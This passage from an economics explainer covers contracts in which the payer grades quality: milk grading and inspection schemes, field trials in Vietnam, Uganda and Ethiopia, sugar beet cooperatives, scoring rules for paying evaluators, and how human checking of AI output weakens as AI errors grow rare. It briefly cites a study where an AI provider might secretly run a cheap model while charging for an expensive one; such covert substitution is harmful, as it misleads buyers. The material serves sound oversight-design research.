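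Suppose the farmer will buy the feed if a bad grade feels $33 worse than a good one. If the farmer would pay $12 to avoid a coin flip to win or lose $50, adding a coin flip for about $86 to the usual payment would make it feel $33 worse. If the farmer would pay only $1.25 to avoid the $50 flip, the added flip would have to be for about $260. No gamble would work with a farmer who didn't mind risk at all.

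The gamble has to happen as soon as the grade is in. Until the coin lands, both sides would prefer to replace the gamble with a sure payment somewhere in between, which would make a bad report profitable for the dairy again. Once it has landed, the winner has no reason to renegotiate. Lang suggests that real contracts contain such gambles in less obvious forms, such as stock options, whose value depends on events outside the worker's control, or arbitration with an uncertain result. The dairy also must not be able to influence the outcome of the gamble, which rules out an arbitrator who depends on the dairy for work.

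The gamble becomes much cheaper if the farmer can sometimes judge the milk, because the dairy can then pay an ordinary bonus for each grade and use the gamble only when its grade contradicts the farmer's assessment. In Lang's model, an honest dairy and an honest farmer never disagree, so the gamble never takes place and costs nothing. The payer therefore gains by explaining to agents what it is looking for, since an agent who understands the standard can better detect a false grade.

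But the threatened payout must be large if the agent can seldom judge the work. The average payout in a dispute has to equal the highest ordinary payment divided by the probability that the agent can judge the work. If a farmer can judge one delivery in ten, the average payout has to be ten times the highest ordinary payment, and few dairies would agree to that.

It is also not always worth basing pay on the agent's own assessment. In *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, Chen, Chen and Ho (2016) model a payer and an agent who see related but imperfect signals. They found that if the agent dislikes risk and the payer's signal is sufficiently more precise than the agent's, pay should depend only on what the payer reports. In work with Tan, Macleod found that contracts are much harder to design when an expert agent, such as a doctor or financial adviser, reports first.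 A specialist evaluator who knows more about the tests than the client does is probably more like these expert agents.

### Second opinions and random inspection

A retest by an independent laboratory is a simpler way to catch a false grade. Suppose the laboratory keeps a sealed sample of each delivery and retests some of those the dairy graded low. If it finds a false grade, the dairy owes the bonus plus a $300 penalty. An undetected lie saves the dairy $33 and a detected one costs it $300, so lying loses the dairy money on average if the laboratory retests at least 10% of the low grades. If each retest costs $20, retesting 10% adds an average of $2 per low grade. Nothing has to go to charity, and an honest dairy never pays the penalty if the retest is accurate.

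Researchers have also studied second opinions as a way for an honest payer to learn more about what the agent did. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) consider a company that buys text or code from an AI provider and grades its quality, but can't see which model produced it. The provider could charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one. The company gets a rough signal of quality for free, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer look.

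Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract for data from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' answers with those of a reference model. They assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2 to the buyer. Under the best contract, the buyer would pay 3 cents for any answer longer than 250 characters without checking it, send shorter answers to human judges, and pay 47 cents for each one they preferred to the reference. The buyer's net gain was 14% larger than under the best contract that didn't adapt to the first signal, length. No provider worked under the contract, but these calculations from benchmark results show that checking every answer can be wasteful. With a second dataset, on software bugs, the best policy depended on the price of testing. When tests were cheap, the buyer should look more closely after a perfect first result. At a higher price it should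 do so only after a complete failure, and at a still higher price never.

A second opinion can also cost more than it is worth. An earlier version of *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, describes a task that, if the units are dollars, costs the agent $1 to do well and is worth $2 to the payer. The first signal reveals nothing, and a full inspection costs $1. Paying for both the inspection and the agent's work uses up the whole $2. If the two sides had trusted each other, good work would have created a gain of $1.

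Random inspection seems to avoid this problem. Suppose the farmer gets a bonus only when an inspection finds top-grade milk. The dairy could inspect every delivery and pay $33 for each success, or inspect one in a hundred and pay $3,333. The farmer's average reward is the same, but the dairy spends a hundredth as much on inspections. It could save even more by inspecting one in ten thousand and paying $333,333. Saig and colleagues proved that when the payer can commit to an inspection probability, there is often no best contract, because the payer can always improve on any contract by inspecting less often and promising a larger bonus.

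No sensible farmer would rely on that promise. Winning the $333,333 once would take an average of more than 270 years of weekly deliveries, and the dairy might not have the money. The odds are also hard to believe. After the farmer has bought the feed, an inspection can only cost the dairy money, both for the test and for any bonus, so the dairy would prefer to skip it and claim that the delivery wasn't selected. The farmer couldn't detect this from a few weeks without an inspection, because inspections would be rare even if the dairy kept its promise.

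Saig and colleagues examined two restrictions that rule out such contracts. Under the first, the payer cannot commit to the odds of inspecting, so it inspects at random only if it is indifferent between inspecting and not. Under the second, an inspection can reduce the agent's pay but never raise it. Either restriction ensures that a best contract exists, and random inspection can still save money compared with a fixed rule.

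The feed example can satisfy both. Suppose the dairy pays the full price for every delivery it doesn't inspect, each inspection costs the dairy $20, and the farmer loses $67 for each delivery that fails. Even with the feed, 30% of deliveries would fail, so an inspection saves the dairy an average of $20, which is what it costs. The dairy does equally well whether or not it inspects, so the farmer can believe that it will inspect half of the deliveries. Skipping the feed would raise the chance of failing an inspection by 30 percentage points. With half of the deliveries inspected, that would cost the farmer an average of $10 per delivery, the price of the feed.

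A dairy that can cut the price after an inspection has a reason to inspect, so its threat to do so is believable. But it also gains $67 whenever the milk fails, so if its own laboratory does the testing, the farmer has as little reason to trust the second result as the first.

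## Field evidence from contracts in which the buyer grades the goods

Saenger and colleagues studied Vinamilk, a dairy company in Vietnam that pays its contract farmers according to the fat and solids in their milk. The experiment tested whether farmers do more when they can check the company's readings.

The researchers randomly selected some farmers and gave each of them three vouchers. Each voucher paid for an independent laboratory to test a duplicate sample of the farmer's milk, so the farmer could compare the result with the company's. The other farmers delivered to the same company but received no vouchers. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been similar at the start in herd size, skill and trust in the company.

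The company couldn't see when a farmer used a voucher, so it couldn't report accurately on those days and lower the results on all the others. As far as it knew, a second laboratory might contradict any reading, so three vouchers could protect a farmer for far more than three deliveries. The company also couldn't tell a farmer who had used all three from one who still had some left.

Farmers with vouchers used 12% more inputs than farmers without, and their output also rose significantly. In the earlier model, effort is proportional to γ, the share of each quality point for which the farmer expects credit. If inputs are proportional to effort, a 12% rise would correspond to the vouchers raising γ from about 0.89 to 1, which would mean the distrust was fairly mild. This comparison is rough because feed increases the quantity of milk as well as its quality.

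Higher output doesn't by itself make a farmer better off. A farmer whose weekly spending on inputs rises from $100 to $112 gains only if the extra milk and better grades bring in more than $12 a week. The farmers presumably expected that they would. But a statistically significant rise in output means only that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. It doesn't show how much of the gain remained after they paid for the inputs.

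The vouchers could have worked by stopping the company from cheating, or by reassuring farmers that it wasn't cheating. If the company had kept under-reporting quality, its readings would have been lower than the independent laboratory's. If it had switched to honest reports, grades would have jumped before farmers changed what they fed their cows. Saenger and colleagues concluded that the company had not been under-reporting. Like the honest dairy in the earlier example, it had been getting less effort from farmers because they distrusted it.

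### Other explanations for the Vietnamese result

Farmers who received vouchers also attended a workshop. It may have reminded them that fat and solids set the price, or made them feel that someone was watching how they farmed, so some of the 12% may come from the workshop. Comparing farmers who had only the workshop with farmers who had both would separate the two effects.

The farmers also had one main buyer, which faced little competition for their milk. A farmer who suspects a low reading but can't sell elsewhere can't easily punish the company, so an independent test helps more there than it would where several dairies compete. But a company without rivals also needn't worry that farmers it has helped to produce better milk will sell that milk elsewhere. The 12% figure is an estimate for this kind of market and may not hold in another.

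The scheme cost too much to run on a large scale. A cheaper version might still keep the company uncertain about which samples a second laboratory would test, since that uncertainty produced most of the scheme's effect. A farmers' association could secretly send off a few samples a month on behalf of all its members and publish how the results compared with the company's. The members would have to trust the association, but it would gain nothing from a low grade.

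The vouchers checked the company's reports without restricting what it could do about bad milk. Outside enforcement can go wrong when it restricts how a buyer responds to poor quality. In *Contract Enforcement, Social Efficiency, and Distribution*, Wu and Roe (2007) had people trade as buyers and growers in a laboratory market where buyers were concentrated. The two sides' combined earnings rose when a third party enforced contracts perfectly. They did not necessarily fall when enforcement was imperfect, because many pairs found ways to keep each other honest. Some buyers and growers still behaved opportunistically, and some growers ended up with less than they would have accepted at the start.

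Partial or one-sided enforcement did the most damage in Wu and Roe's experiment, causing significant losses because it took away the informal tools that traders had been using on each other. For example, a court might make a dairy pay the promised price for every litre but be unable to tell whether a farmer has watered the milk. The dairy could then no longer hold back part of the payment when it suspects water, so it may offer every farmer a lower price. Similarly, in Baker and colleagues' model, a better objective measure can destroy a firm's discretionary bonus. But Wu and Roe's participants played for only an afternoon, and farmers who have sold to the same dairy for ten years may have informal tools that survive partial or one-sided enforcement.

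### When the growers own the factory

Farmers might not need an independent laboratory if they owned the company's laboratory. The North American sugar beet industry is a rough test of this, because growers own some of the factories and outside investors have owned others.

Ten tonnes of beets with a sugar content of 17% hold 1.7 tonnes of sugar. A factory might extract 90% of that sugar (1.53 tonnes) if the beets are fairly pure, but only 80% (1.36 tonnes) if they contain more impurities. Growers in western regions have commonly worked under a contract that pays the same for both loads, because payment depends only on the sugar in the beets. An extractable sugar contract instead pays for the sugar the factory should be able to extract, which gives growers a reason to care about purity.

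Balbach (1998), in *The effect of ownership on contract structure, costs, and quality*, found that grower-owned refiners in the United States used different contracts from investor-owned ones, and that the difference improved both processing efficiency and the growers' returns. The grower-owned firms were the main users of the extractable sugar contract.

Sykuta and Cook (2001), in *A New Institutional Economics Approach to Contracts and Cooperatives*, offer trust as the explanation. Whatever an investor-owned factory pays its growers reduces what is left for its shareholders, so growers expect it to hide information that would raise their pay. A cooperative returns its surplus to the growers according to how much they deliver, so it gains little by understating everyone's purity. Sykuta and Cook therefore predicted that investor-owned firms would rely on measures that growers can easily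 verify, and would bring in third parties more often than cooperatives would. A cooperative's laboratory could still favour one member over another, as can happen whenever payments come from a shared pool.

Hueth and Melkonyan (2002), in *Quality Measurement and Contract Design*, doubted that ownership was the reason. Of the eleven processors they counted in the United States and Canada, five adjusted pay for purity in some way. Rogers Sugar, an investor-owned firm in Alberta, used a version of the extractable sugar contract, while the Michigan growers' cooperative used a contract that rewards purity only weakly. The procedures for measuring sugar and purity were also standard across the industry, which made distrust less likely to matter.

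Hueth and Melkonyan's own explanation was nitrogen fertiliser, which makes beets grow larger but less pure. Paying for purity discourages growers from using too much of it. Where nitrogen adds a lot of weight and hardly affects purity, a factory has little reason to discourage its use, whoever owns the factory. Contracts varied by region as this explanation suggests, but Hueth and Melkonyan acknowledged that there were too few processors to reject either explanation statistically.

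Comparing contracts from before and after growers bought the factories would be more informative. According to the thesis *A case of uncertainty in the vertical integration decision*, investors owned all nine US beet processors in 1970, and growers owned all nine by about 2010. If distrust had been the main obstacle, factories should have started paying for purity soon after growers bought them, whether or not nitrogen was a problem in their region. Without that comparison, the beet contracts are weaker evidence about trust than the Vietnamese experiment, where random assignment decided which farmers could check the buyer.

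### Better milk at the same price

The Vietnamese farmers already had a contract that paid for quality. But in much of Uganda's dairy trade, buyers pay the same for every litre they accept, so there is no quality bonus for trustworthy measurement to affect.

Measurement by the buyer can still expose cheating by others. Many Ugandan farmers hand their milk to a transporter and don't see what the buyer receives. *Signed, sealed, delivered* (2025), from the International Growth Centre, a research organisation, summarises a randomised trial in which some farmers received text-message receipts for their deliveries. Farmers who got receipts delivered milk that was less diluted. They were 20 to 26 percentage points more likely to spot a discrepancy and 14 to 17 points more likely to leave a dishonest transporter. Transporters may have become more careful with all their customers, including the comparison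 group, in which case these figures understate the effect. Among farmers who took their own milk to the buyer, receipts made deliveries more likely but did not raise the average volume.

Van Campenhout, Ariong and colleagues (2026), in *When Quality (Doesn’t) Pay*, gave better equipment to the buyers instead. Ugandan collection centres buy milk from farmers and traders, chill it and sell it in bulk. Most check only for freshness and obvious added water. The researchers sorted 124 centres into 95 groups of close neighbours and chose about half the groups at random. Centres in those groups got an electronic analyser, which measures fat, other solids and added water in under a minute, and a tablet for recording the results. The centres also got posters telling farmers they could ask for a free test.

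After about a year, the researchers visited without warning and tested every delivery for a day, collecting 2,518 samples. In the comparison group, 11% of deliveries contained more than 5% added water, compared with 5% at centres that had been offered analysers. Average fat content was also 0.11 percentage points higher at those centres, on a base of 3.88%. Protein and other solids, which depend on breed and feeding, did not change measurably.

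The effect of a working analyser was probably larger than this, because by the end 61% of the centres in the treatment group had one, and so did 24% of the centres in the comparison group. Some machines broke, others went unused, and a few ended up in comparison centres.

Yet farmers who sold to the equipped centres got about the same price as other farmers and were no more likely to report a quality bonus. Before the experiment, 27% of the centres in the comparison group had said that they paid extra for better milk. But these centres paid an average of 798 shillings a litre and the rest paid 790, a gap that chance could easily explain. The centres that reported paying a premium may have meant only that they accepted the milk.

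Quality improved anyway because centres can refuse milk, and an analyser helps them tell more reliably which milk to refuse. Farmers also have more reason to believe a refusal than a low grade. Centres in the comparison group bought milk for about 1,075 shillings a litre and sold it for about 1,200, so refusing a good litre cost them about 125 shillings. Under a flat price with a minimum standard, unlike under a graded price, the buyer therefore usually loses money by calling good milk poor, unless it can use the threat of refusal to bargain the price down.

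But the threat works only on farmers whose milk might fail. A farmer whose milk already passes gains nothing from better feed, and Van Campenhout and colleagues found no change in feeding or pasture management. The centres had no reason to ask for richer milk, because processors announce a fixed price per litre for two weeks at a time and wouldn't pay more for it. Food Security Portal's *When milk quality pays* explains that the project began with the hope that making quality visible would lead processors to offer premiums, and that farmers would invest to earn a share of them.

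In Vietnam, by contrast, penalties for poor milk and bonuses for good milk both led farmers to invest more in quality, and bonuses had the stronger effect. Van Campenhout and colleagues cite this result from an experiment by Saenger and other researchers.

### A premium that stopped with the traders

Since no premium had appeared in Uganda, Van Campenhout and colleagues paid one themselves. In November 2025 they worked with 99 traders who bought milk from farmers and delivered it to 19 of the equipped centres. They randomly chose 47 to receive a daily bonus for fat and other solids above the East African standards. The other 52 had their milk tested and saw the readings but got no bonus, so any difference between the groups should come from the money rather than the information.

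The bonus averaged 27,000 shillings a day in the first two weeks, although half of the payments were below 12,000. That average was about equal to the whole daily margin of a trader without the bonus, who delivered about 270 litres a day at a typical margin of 100 shillings a litre.

At first, almost all the milk met the standard, because it was the rainy season and the cows were eating well. Traders with the bonus delivered 126 more litres a day, an increase of nearly half, but their milk was not measurably richer. After two weeks the researchers raised the fat threshold from 3.3% to 3.9% without warning. The traders kept up their volumes and, after about a week, began to deliver milk with an average of 0.17 percentage points more fat than the comparison group's.

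Some of that 0.17 may reflect which farmers the traders bought from. If traders with the bonus sought out the farmers with the richest milk, traders without it were left with the rest, and the gap between the two groups would grow even if the cows produced no more fat.

Farmers who sold to traders with the bonus received about 17 shillings a litre less than other farmers, who received 906 on average. The evidence that prices fell is borderline after correcting for the number of outcomes the researchers tested. The traders' own reports of what they paid show a smaller gap, which could be due to chance. But neither set of figures suggests that traders shared the premium.

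The traders had little reason to share the bonus with farmers, because the researchers paid it privately and the farmers didn't know to ask for it. The traders also had analyser readings that the farmers couldn't check, and could use them to argue that the milk was poor. In effect, the experiment made measurement more trustworthy when traders sold to the centre, but left it under the payer's control when farmers sold to traders. Van Campenhout and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that the richest milk came from remote areas where few traders compete and prices are lower to begin with.

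Traders don't always keep all the extra money they receive. Van Campenhout and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment in Sierra Leone, where cocoa traders who received a subsidy passed much of it on to farmers through higher prices or credit. That subsidy did not depend on quality, so a trader could gain from it by outbidding rivals for any farmer's cocoa. In Kenya, however, maize traders whose costs fell passed only about 22% of the saving on to their customers. The Ugandan bonus also lasted only 31 days, which is too short for farmers to buy better cows or for word of the bonus to spread far. Over several years, farmers might learn what their milk was worth and bargain for a better price.

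### A buyer who pays for good maize

With milk, it is hard to tell whether buyers ignore quality because they can't see it or because they have no use for it, but maize is easier to inspect. In *Market Access and Quality Upgrading*, Bold, Ghisolfi and colleagues (2021) ran four studies among small farmers in western Uganda. They began by comparing simple checks at the farm gate with laboratory tests. The maize was generally poor, and the checks predicted the laboratory results well, so a trader who wanted good maize could have recognised at least some of it.

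The researchers then gave a randomly chosen group of farmers a package of post-harvest services that improved their maize. Traders paid these farmers the same price they paid other farmers, so a farmer who had bought the services would have lost the money.

Next, they arranged for a Ugandan company that mills maize and sells high-quality flour in Kampala to pay a premium for good grain in randomly chosen villages. The company based the premium on how much less waste and defective grain good maize contains. Farmers in these villages also received training. Over four seasons, most of them began selling high-quality maize, and their profits from maize rose by 40% to 80% compared with those of farmers in the other villages.

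Part of the gain went to farmers who never sold to the company. Other traders in the same villages raised their prices, even for ordinary maize, which accounted for about 30% of the increase in the average price. They presumably had to pay more to keep their suppliers once they had a rival. In the Ugandan dairy experiment the money went to the farmers' existing customers, whereas here it came with a new customer who dealt with farmers directly.

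The training could have been the real cause, so the fourth study offered training alone in a neighbouring district. Farmers there did not change their methods, and their yields and revenue stayed about the same. Training may still have been necessary for the premium to work, since nobody tested the premium without it. Because training alone failed, it is also a little less likely that the Vietnamese workshop explains much of the rise in inputs there, though a workshop about milk tests is different from several seasons of farming advice.

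### Why traders may ignore a trusted certificate

The company in the maize study bought grain from farmers and sold flour in the capital, so it controlled everything in between. Most grain instead passes through small traders, who buy a few sacks at a time and tip them all into one truck. Even if each sack had a certificate from a laboratory that everybody trusted, mixing the grain would make it impossible to tell which certificate applied to which grain.

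Abate, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Buyers’ response to third-party quality certification*, studied this problem among wheat traders in Ethiopia. About a quarter of the wheat there is high quality, and millers appear willing to pay considerably more for it. But protein content and flour yield cannot be judged by eye, and local traders pay nearly the same price for all wheat. A farmer typically sells about 50 kg at a time and a truck holds 5 tonnes, so a trader needs about a hundred purchases to fill one.

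Keeping certified wheat separate requires extra storage or transport, more careful records and sometimes a second set of customers. Suppose this costs a trader $60 per market day and certified wheat earns an extra $2 a sack. The trader needs 30 certified sacks to break even. If 100 farmers each bring one sack and 20% of the sacks are certified, there are only 20, so the trader mixes all the wheat together. If 40% are certified, or if 200 farmers come instead of 100, there are 40, and keeping them separate is profitable.

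Farmers have no reason to pay for a certificate if traders won't pay more for certified wheat, and traders won't pay more until enough farmers have certificates. Everyone may be acting sensibly, yet nobody certifies their wheat, even though both sides would do better if they all switched.

Abate and colleagues had 178 traders play a game based on their daily work. Before each round, a trader learned how many farmers might come and what share of the wheat was certified, then decided whether to pay the fixed cost of keeping certified wheat separate. More traders paid when the certified share was larger, and the effect was stronger in larger markets, as the theory predicts.

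The traders did not respond to the quality of the uncertified wheat, although they should have, because a trader gains less by dealing in certified sacks when most uncertified wheat is also good. Many traders also accepted and rejected individual lots in ways that reduced their earnings. Abate and colleagues found little evidence that dislike of risk or common errors of judgement explained this, so the game may have been too complicated for some players. Traders might do better in a market they know, but they would also have to guess how many farmers had certificates, which they were told in the game.

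### Three conditions for a quality payment to work

A payment for quality gives the producer a reason to work harder if someone measures quality credibly, someone pays for the difference, and enough of the money reaches the person who makes the effort. In the model, effort was γb/c, where b is the bonus per point and c sets the cost of effort. If an intermediary passes on only a share s of the bonus, effort becomes

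e = sγb/c

Because the terms multiply, a value at or near zero in any one of them can cancel the effect of the others. The Vietnamese farmers already had a bonus and a direct contract, so raising γ was enough to get a response. In Uganda's collection centres, γ rose but b stayed at zero. When the researchers then paid traders a bonus, s was close to zero for the farmers. The maize buyer provided both b and s by paying a bonus and dealing with farmers directly.

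Partial failures also compound. With a bonus of $100 and c = 10, a farmer who expects credit for 60% of each point and receives half of the bonus supplies 3 units of effort instead of 10. An independent laboratory alone would raise effort to 5 units, and direct payment alone would raise it to 6. Together they would raise it to 10, a gain of 7 units, compared with 5 for the two separate gains combined. An experiment that introduces trusted testing and finds little effect therefore does not show that trust is unimportant, because the same testing might have a much larger effect where farmers receive the full bonus.

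Abate and colleagues use a similar list of requirements for certification. One is that farmers must be able to improve their crop, which the formula includes only implicitly, in c. If a farmer can't afford better feed or a better breed, no payment will raise the fat content of the milk in the short run. The formula also leaves out the refusal of bad milk, which reduced watering down in Uganda without any bonus.

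The person who does the work may not be the one who signs the contract. A farm owner may collect the bonus while a worker on a fixed wage does the milking and decides how carefully to clean the equipment. Similarly, a client may pay a testing firm for accuracy while a salaried analyst decides whether to spend another day looking for a fault.

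## How payment shapes the effort an evaluator puts into measuring

How reassuring a null result is depends on how long the search was. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product has a certain flaw. If the flaw is there, each attempt to trigger it, or probe, succeeds 1% of the time. After n probes that find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is

0.3 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.7)

After 50 empty probes this is still about 21%. After 500 it is about 0.3%. Either way, the report says "we found no flaw".

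A client who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to have run 50 probes or 500 should estimate the chance of a flaw at about 12%. That estimate is too low if the evaluator ran 50, and about forty times too high if the evaluator ran 500. An evaluator who ran 500 gets no credit for the extra 450 probes, and the client may hold back a product that is almost certainly sound.

A client who trusted a log of the evaluator's probes could pay for each one. But 500 probes that differ by a word may reveal less than 50 well-chosen ones, and a client who could judge the quality of the probes might not need an evaluator.

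### How long each form of pay keeps an evaluator searching

Suppose each probe costs the evaluator $10 in time and computing, and the evaluator cares only about money. The table compares four ways to pay.

| Payment | Change in expected pay from the first probe | Most probes the evaluator will run | Average payment that depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | $0 | 0 | $0 |
| $5,000 for a pass | −$15 | 0 | $5,000 |
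| $5,000 for a proven flaw | +$15 | 54 | about $630 |
| $5,000 for an accurate report | +$15 | 54 | about $4,130 |

Under a fixed fee, a probe costs the evaluator $10 and earns nothing, so any effort has to come from professional pride or the hope of more work. A bonus for a pass discourages effort further, because the first probe has a 0.3% chance of finding the flaw and costing an honest evaluator $5,000, an average loss of $15 on top of the $10. A dishonest evaluator who would hide the flaw has no reason to look for it.

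With a bonus for a proven flaw, the same 0.3% chance is worth $15, so the first probe pays. But each empty probe makes it less likely that there is anything to find. After 54 of them the chance of a flaw drops below 20%, the next probe is worth less than $10, and the evaluator stops. In general, the evaluator stops when the remaining chance of a flaw falls to

cost of a probe / (success rate × bonus)

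A $50,000 bonus would keep the evaluator searching until the chance was 2%. Getting it down to 0.3% would take about $350,000.

A client who knows these figures can estimate when the evaluator stopped probing, which makes a null result easier to interpret. This works only if the evaluator expects the client to pay for valid flaws. An evaluator who expects the client to accept only 60% of them values the first probe at $9 and never runs it. The client then takes the null result to mean that the chance of a flaw has fallen to 20%, when it is still 30% because nothing was tested.

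Paying for an accurate report has the same effect on effort as paying for a found flaw. An evaluator who does nothing can report "no flaw" and be right 70% of the time, and each probe raises the chance of a correct report by as much as it raises the chance of finding a flaw. But the client pays much more, because it also pays for correct reports that took no work.

Accuracy-linked pay can work even when the evaluator can't prove a finding on the spot. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the cash in the till and hires Bob to check every night that it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, Bob will make whichever report earns the bonus without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

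### Paying for a probability

A yes-or-no report also hides the difference between a 21% chance of a flaw and a 0.3% chance. The client could instead ask for a probability and pay according to how close it comes to the truth. A formula for doing this is called a scoring rule. It is "proper" if the evaluator can't earn more on average by reporting anything other than an honest estimate. The best-known example is the quadratic rule:

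payment = B × [1 − (x − r)²]

Here B is the largest possible payment, r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the flaw exists and 0 if it doesn't. If the evaluator believes the probability is p, the average deduction, as a share of B, is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The expected deduction is smallest when r equals p, so honest reporting pays best. Even then, the evaluator's uncertainty leaves an expected deduction of p(1 − p) × B. Learning the truth is worth that amount to the evaluator because it removes the deduction.

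That is 0.25 of B when p is 0.5, but only 0.0196 when p is 0.02. If an investigation costs $500 and settles the question, the client needs these values of B to make it worthwhile:

| Prior chance of a flaw | Quadratic rule | Best possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% | $2,381 | $1,667 |
| 10% | $5,556 | $5,000 |
| 2% | $25,510 | $25,000 |

The last column follows from a result in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020). They looked for the proper scoring rule that gives an evaluator the strongest reason to investigate when payments must be between zero and a cap. That rule halves the cap the client needs when a flaw is as likely as not, but it hardly helps with a rare flaw, because an evaluator who guesses "no flaw" is already right 98% of the time.

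The best rule reduces the client's average bill. If the flaw has a 2% chance of existing, the client could pay $25,000 when the evaluator says the chance is higher than 2% and the flaw exists, about $510 when the evaluator says it is lower and the flaw doesn't exist, and nothing otherwise. Either guess earns $500 on average without investigating. Investigating earns $1,000 on average, enough to cover the extra $500 of work. Under the quadratic rule, an evaluator who learns the truth always collects the full $25,510.

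The drawback is that the report is coarser, because the payment depends only on whether the estimate is above or below 2%. But this also helps when an investigation is only slightly informative. Suppose the investigation moves the evaluator's estimate from 50% to either 45% or 55%. It is then worth 0.25% of B under the quadratic rule and 5% under the best rule, twenty times as much.

An evaluator needs a larger bonus to take on an investigation that might reveal nothing. According to *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), for a single question with two equally likely answers, the smallest budget that will motivate the work is 2c/s, where c is the cost of the investigation and s is the chance that it reveals the answer. A $500 investigation with a one-in-four chance of success therefore needs a budget of at least $4,000.

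Li and colleagues found that splitting the budget between several questions can be a mistake. Suppose an evaluator investigates ten even-odds questions and has a 10% chance of settling each. If the client spreads a budget B evenly across them, the whole investigation is worth 5% of B to the evaluator. If the evaluator can instead choose afterwards which single answer to stake all of B on, the investigation is worth about 33% of B, because there is a 65% chance that the evaluator has settled at least one question.

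Evaluators who dislike risk may not report honestly even under a proper scoring rule. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid up to $100 under the quadratic rule. An honest report earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. A cautious analyst may prefer to report 50%, which earns $75 for certain.

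A client that knows how much an evaluator dislikes risk can adjust the payments to restore honesty. Liu and Saona proved that without this knowledge, the only payment rules that respond to the estimate and keep every evaluator honest, whatever their attitude to risk, essentially consist of asking which outcome is more likely and paying a fixed bonus if that outcome occurs. Such rules are little use for detecting a rare flaw, because an evaluator whose estimate has jumped from 2% to 40% would still answer "no flaw".

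### What a client can buy from an expert

Economists call the problem of paying someone to find something out "delegated expertise". Demski and Sappington were among the first to study it, in *Delegated Expertise* (1987). In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (1989), Osband considered a forecaster of unknown skill who can make a forecast more precise at a constant cost, when the client can verify neither the cost nor the precision. The client could offer a choice of contracts so that forecasters reveal their skill through their choice, or make forecasters compete. Osband found that competition tends to be worth much more.

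The evaluator may choose what to investigate as well as how hard. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) let the evaluator learn in any way it likes and keep the evidence private. They proved that if the contract can depend on the truth, the client can still get the evaluator to learn whatever the client wants and report it honestly. An ordinary employer often can't do as well, because paying for output can't induce some levels of effort.

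How much this costs the client depends on whether the evaluator can bear a loss. In the 2% example, the client pays $1,000 on average for $500 of work, because an evaluator could earn $500 by guessing. Subtracting $500 from every payment would lower the average to $500, but the evaluator would then owe $500 after a wrong report. A small testing organisation may not have the money or want the risk. Whitmeyer and Zhang found that banning penalties can leave the client paying more than the work costs, and that an evaluator who dislikes risk needs extra pay to accept it.

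The evaluator also needs a reward for being right in either direction. Keppo and Li (2025), in *Three Tiers and Thresholds*, study a junior analyst at an investment firm who recommends whether to back a company. If the firm rewards only successful investments, an analyst who finds bad news will still recommend investing, because advising against it earns no bonus. Keppo and Li showed that a contract with at most two sizes of bonus, and no payment otherwise, can do as well as any other. The $25,000 and $510 payments have that form.

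### Why rare errors make accuracy expensive

People who check an AI system's output routinely face the problem of rare flaws. As the system improves, a worker who approves everything without checking is right more often, so paying the worker enough to make checking worthwhile costs more. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists some ways an organisation might rationally respond: delay adopting the better system, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

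Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model the worker's choice. Let e be the chance that the worker catches an error when there is one, and suppose that effort costs e²/2 dollars an item. If the client pays R for every correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, checking matters only when the AI is wrong, so the worker chooses

e = pR

To get the worker to catch 80% of errors, the client has to pay $8 an item if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $80 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $800 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The client pays this on nearly every item because nearly every answer is right, although the worker's effort costs only 32 cents.

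Yin and colleagues proved that if pay is linear in the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Other formulas might slow this growth, but any rule based only on whether answers are correct must pay a risk-indifferent worker at least a constant times log(1/p), which doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. This bound also applies to bonuses for overall accuracy, for agreeing with other workers and for passing random spot checks. A spot check usually lands on an item the AI got right, which a lazy worker also passes.

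The client could avoid the growth in average pay by rewarding only corrected errors. At an error rate of 0.1% it would still have to offer $800, but it would pay this only once in 1,250 items, or 64 cents an item on average. However, the client would first have to know where the errors were, and it would have to check about a thousand items itself to find one.

Experiments suggest that people respond to an AI's apparent reliability. In an online fact-checking study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a uniform bonus could draw effort to the wrong items, while a bonus tied to each item's difficulty improved the accuracy of people and AI working together.

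### Planting errors on purpose

If errors are too rare to motivate checking, the client can add some. Yin and colleagues propose replacing the AI's answer with a wrong one on a random share ρ of items and paying a bonus b for each one the worker corrects. The worker can't tell these items from the others, so the same effort goes into all of them:

e = ρb

The worker's expected pay no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the client plants errors in 10% of items and pays $8 for each correction, the worker catches 80% of errors at an average cost of 64 cents an item. Planting errors in 1% of items and paying $80 for each correction costs the same on average. This wastes less of the worker's time on answers the client already knows, but more money depends on each planted error.

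Yin and colleagues tested their method on election survey data and protein data. A version that also chose which items to send to workers cost about 80% less than the alternatives for an equally precise estimate on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data. The workers were simulated and responded to money exactly as Yin and colleagues assumed in their model, so neither test shows how real people would behave.

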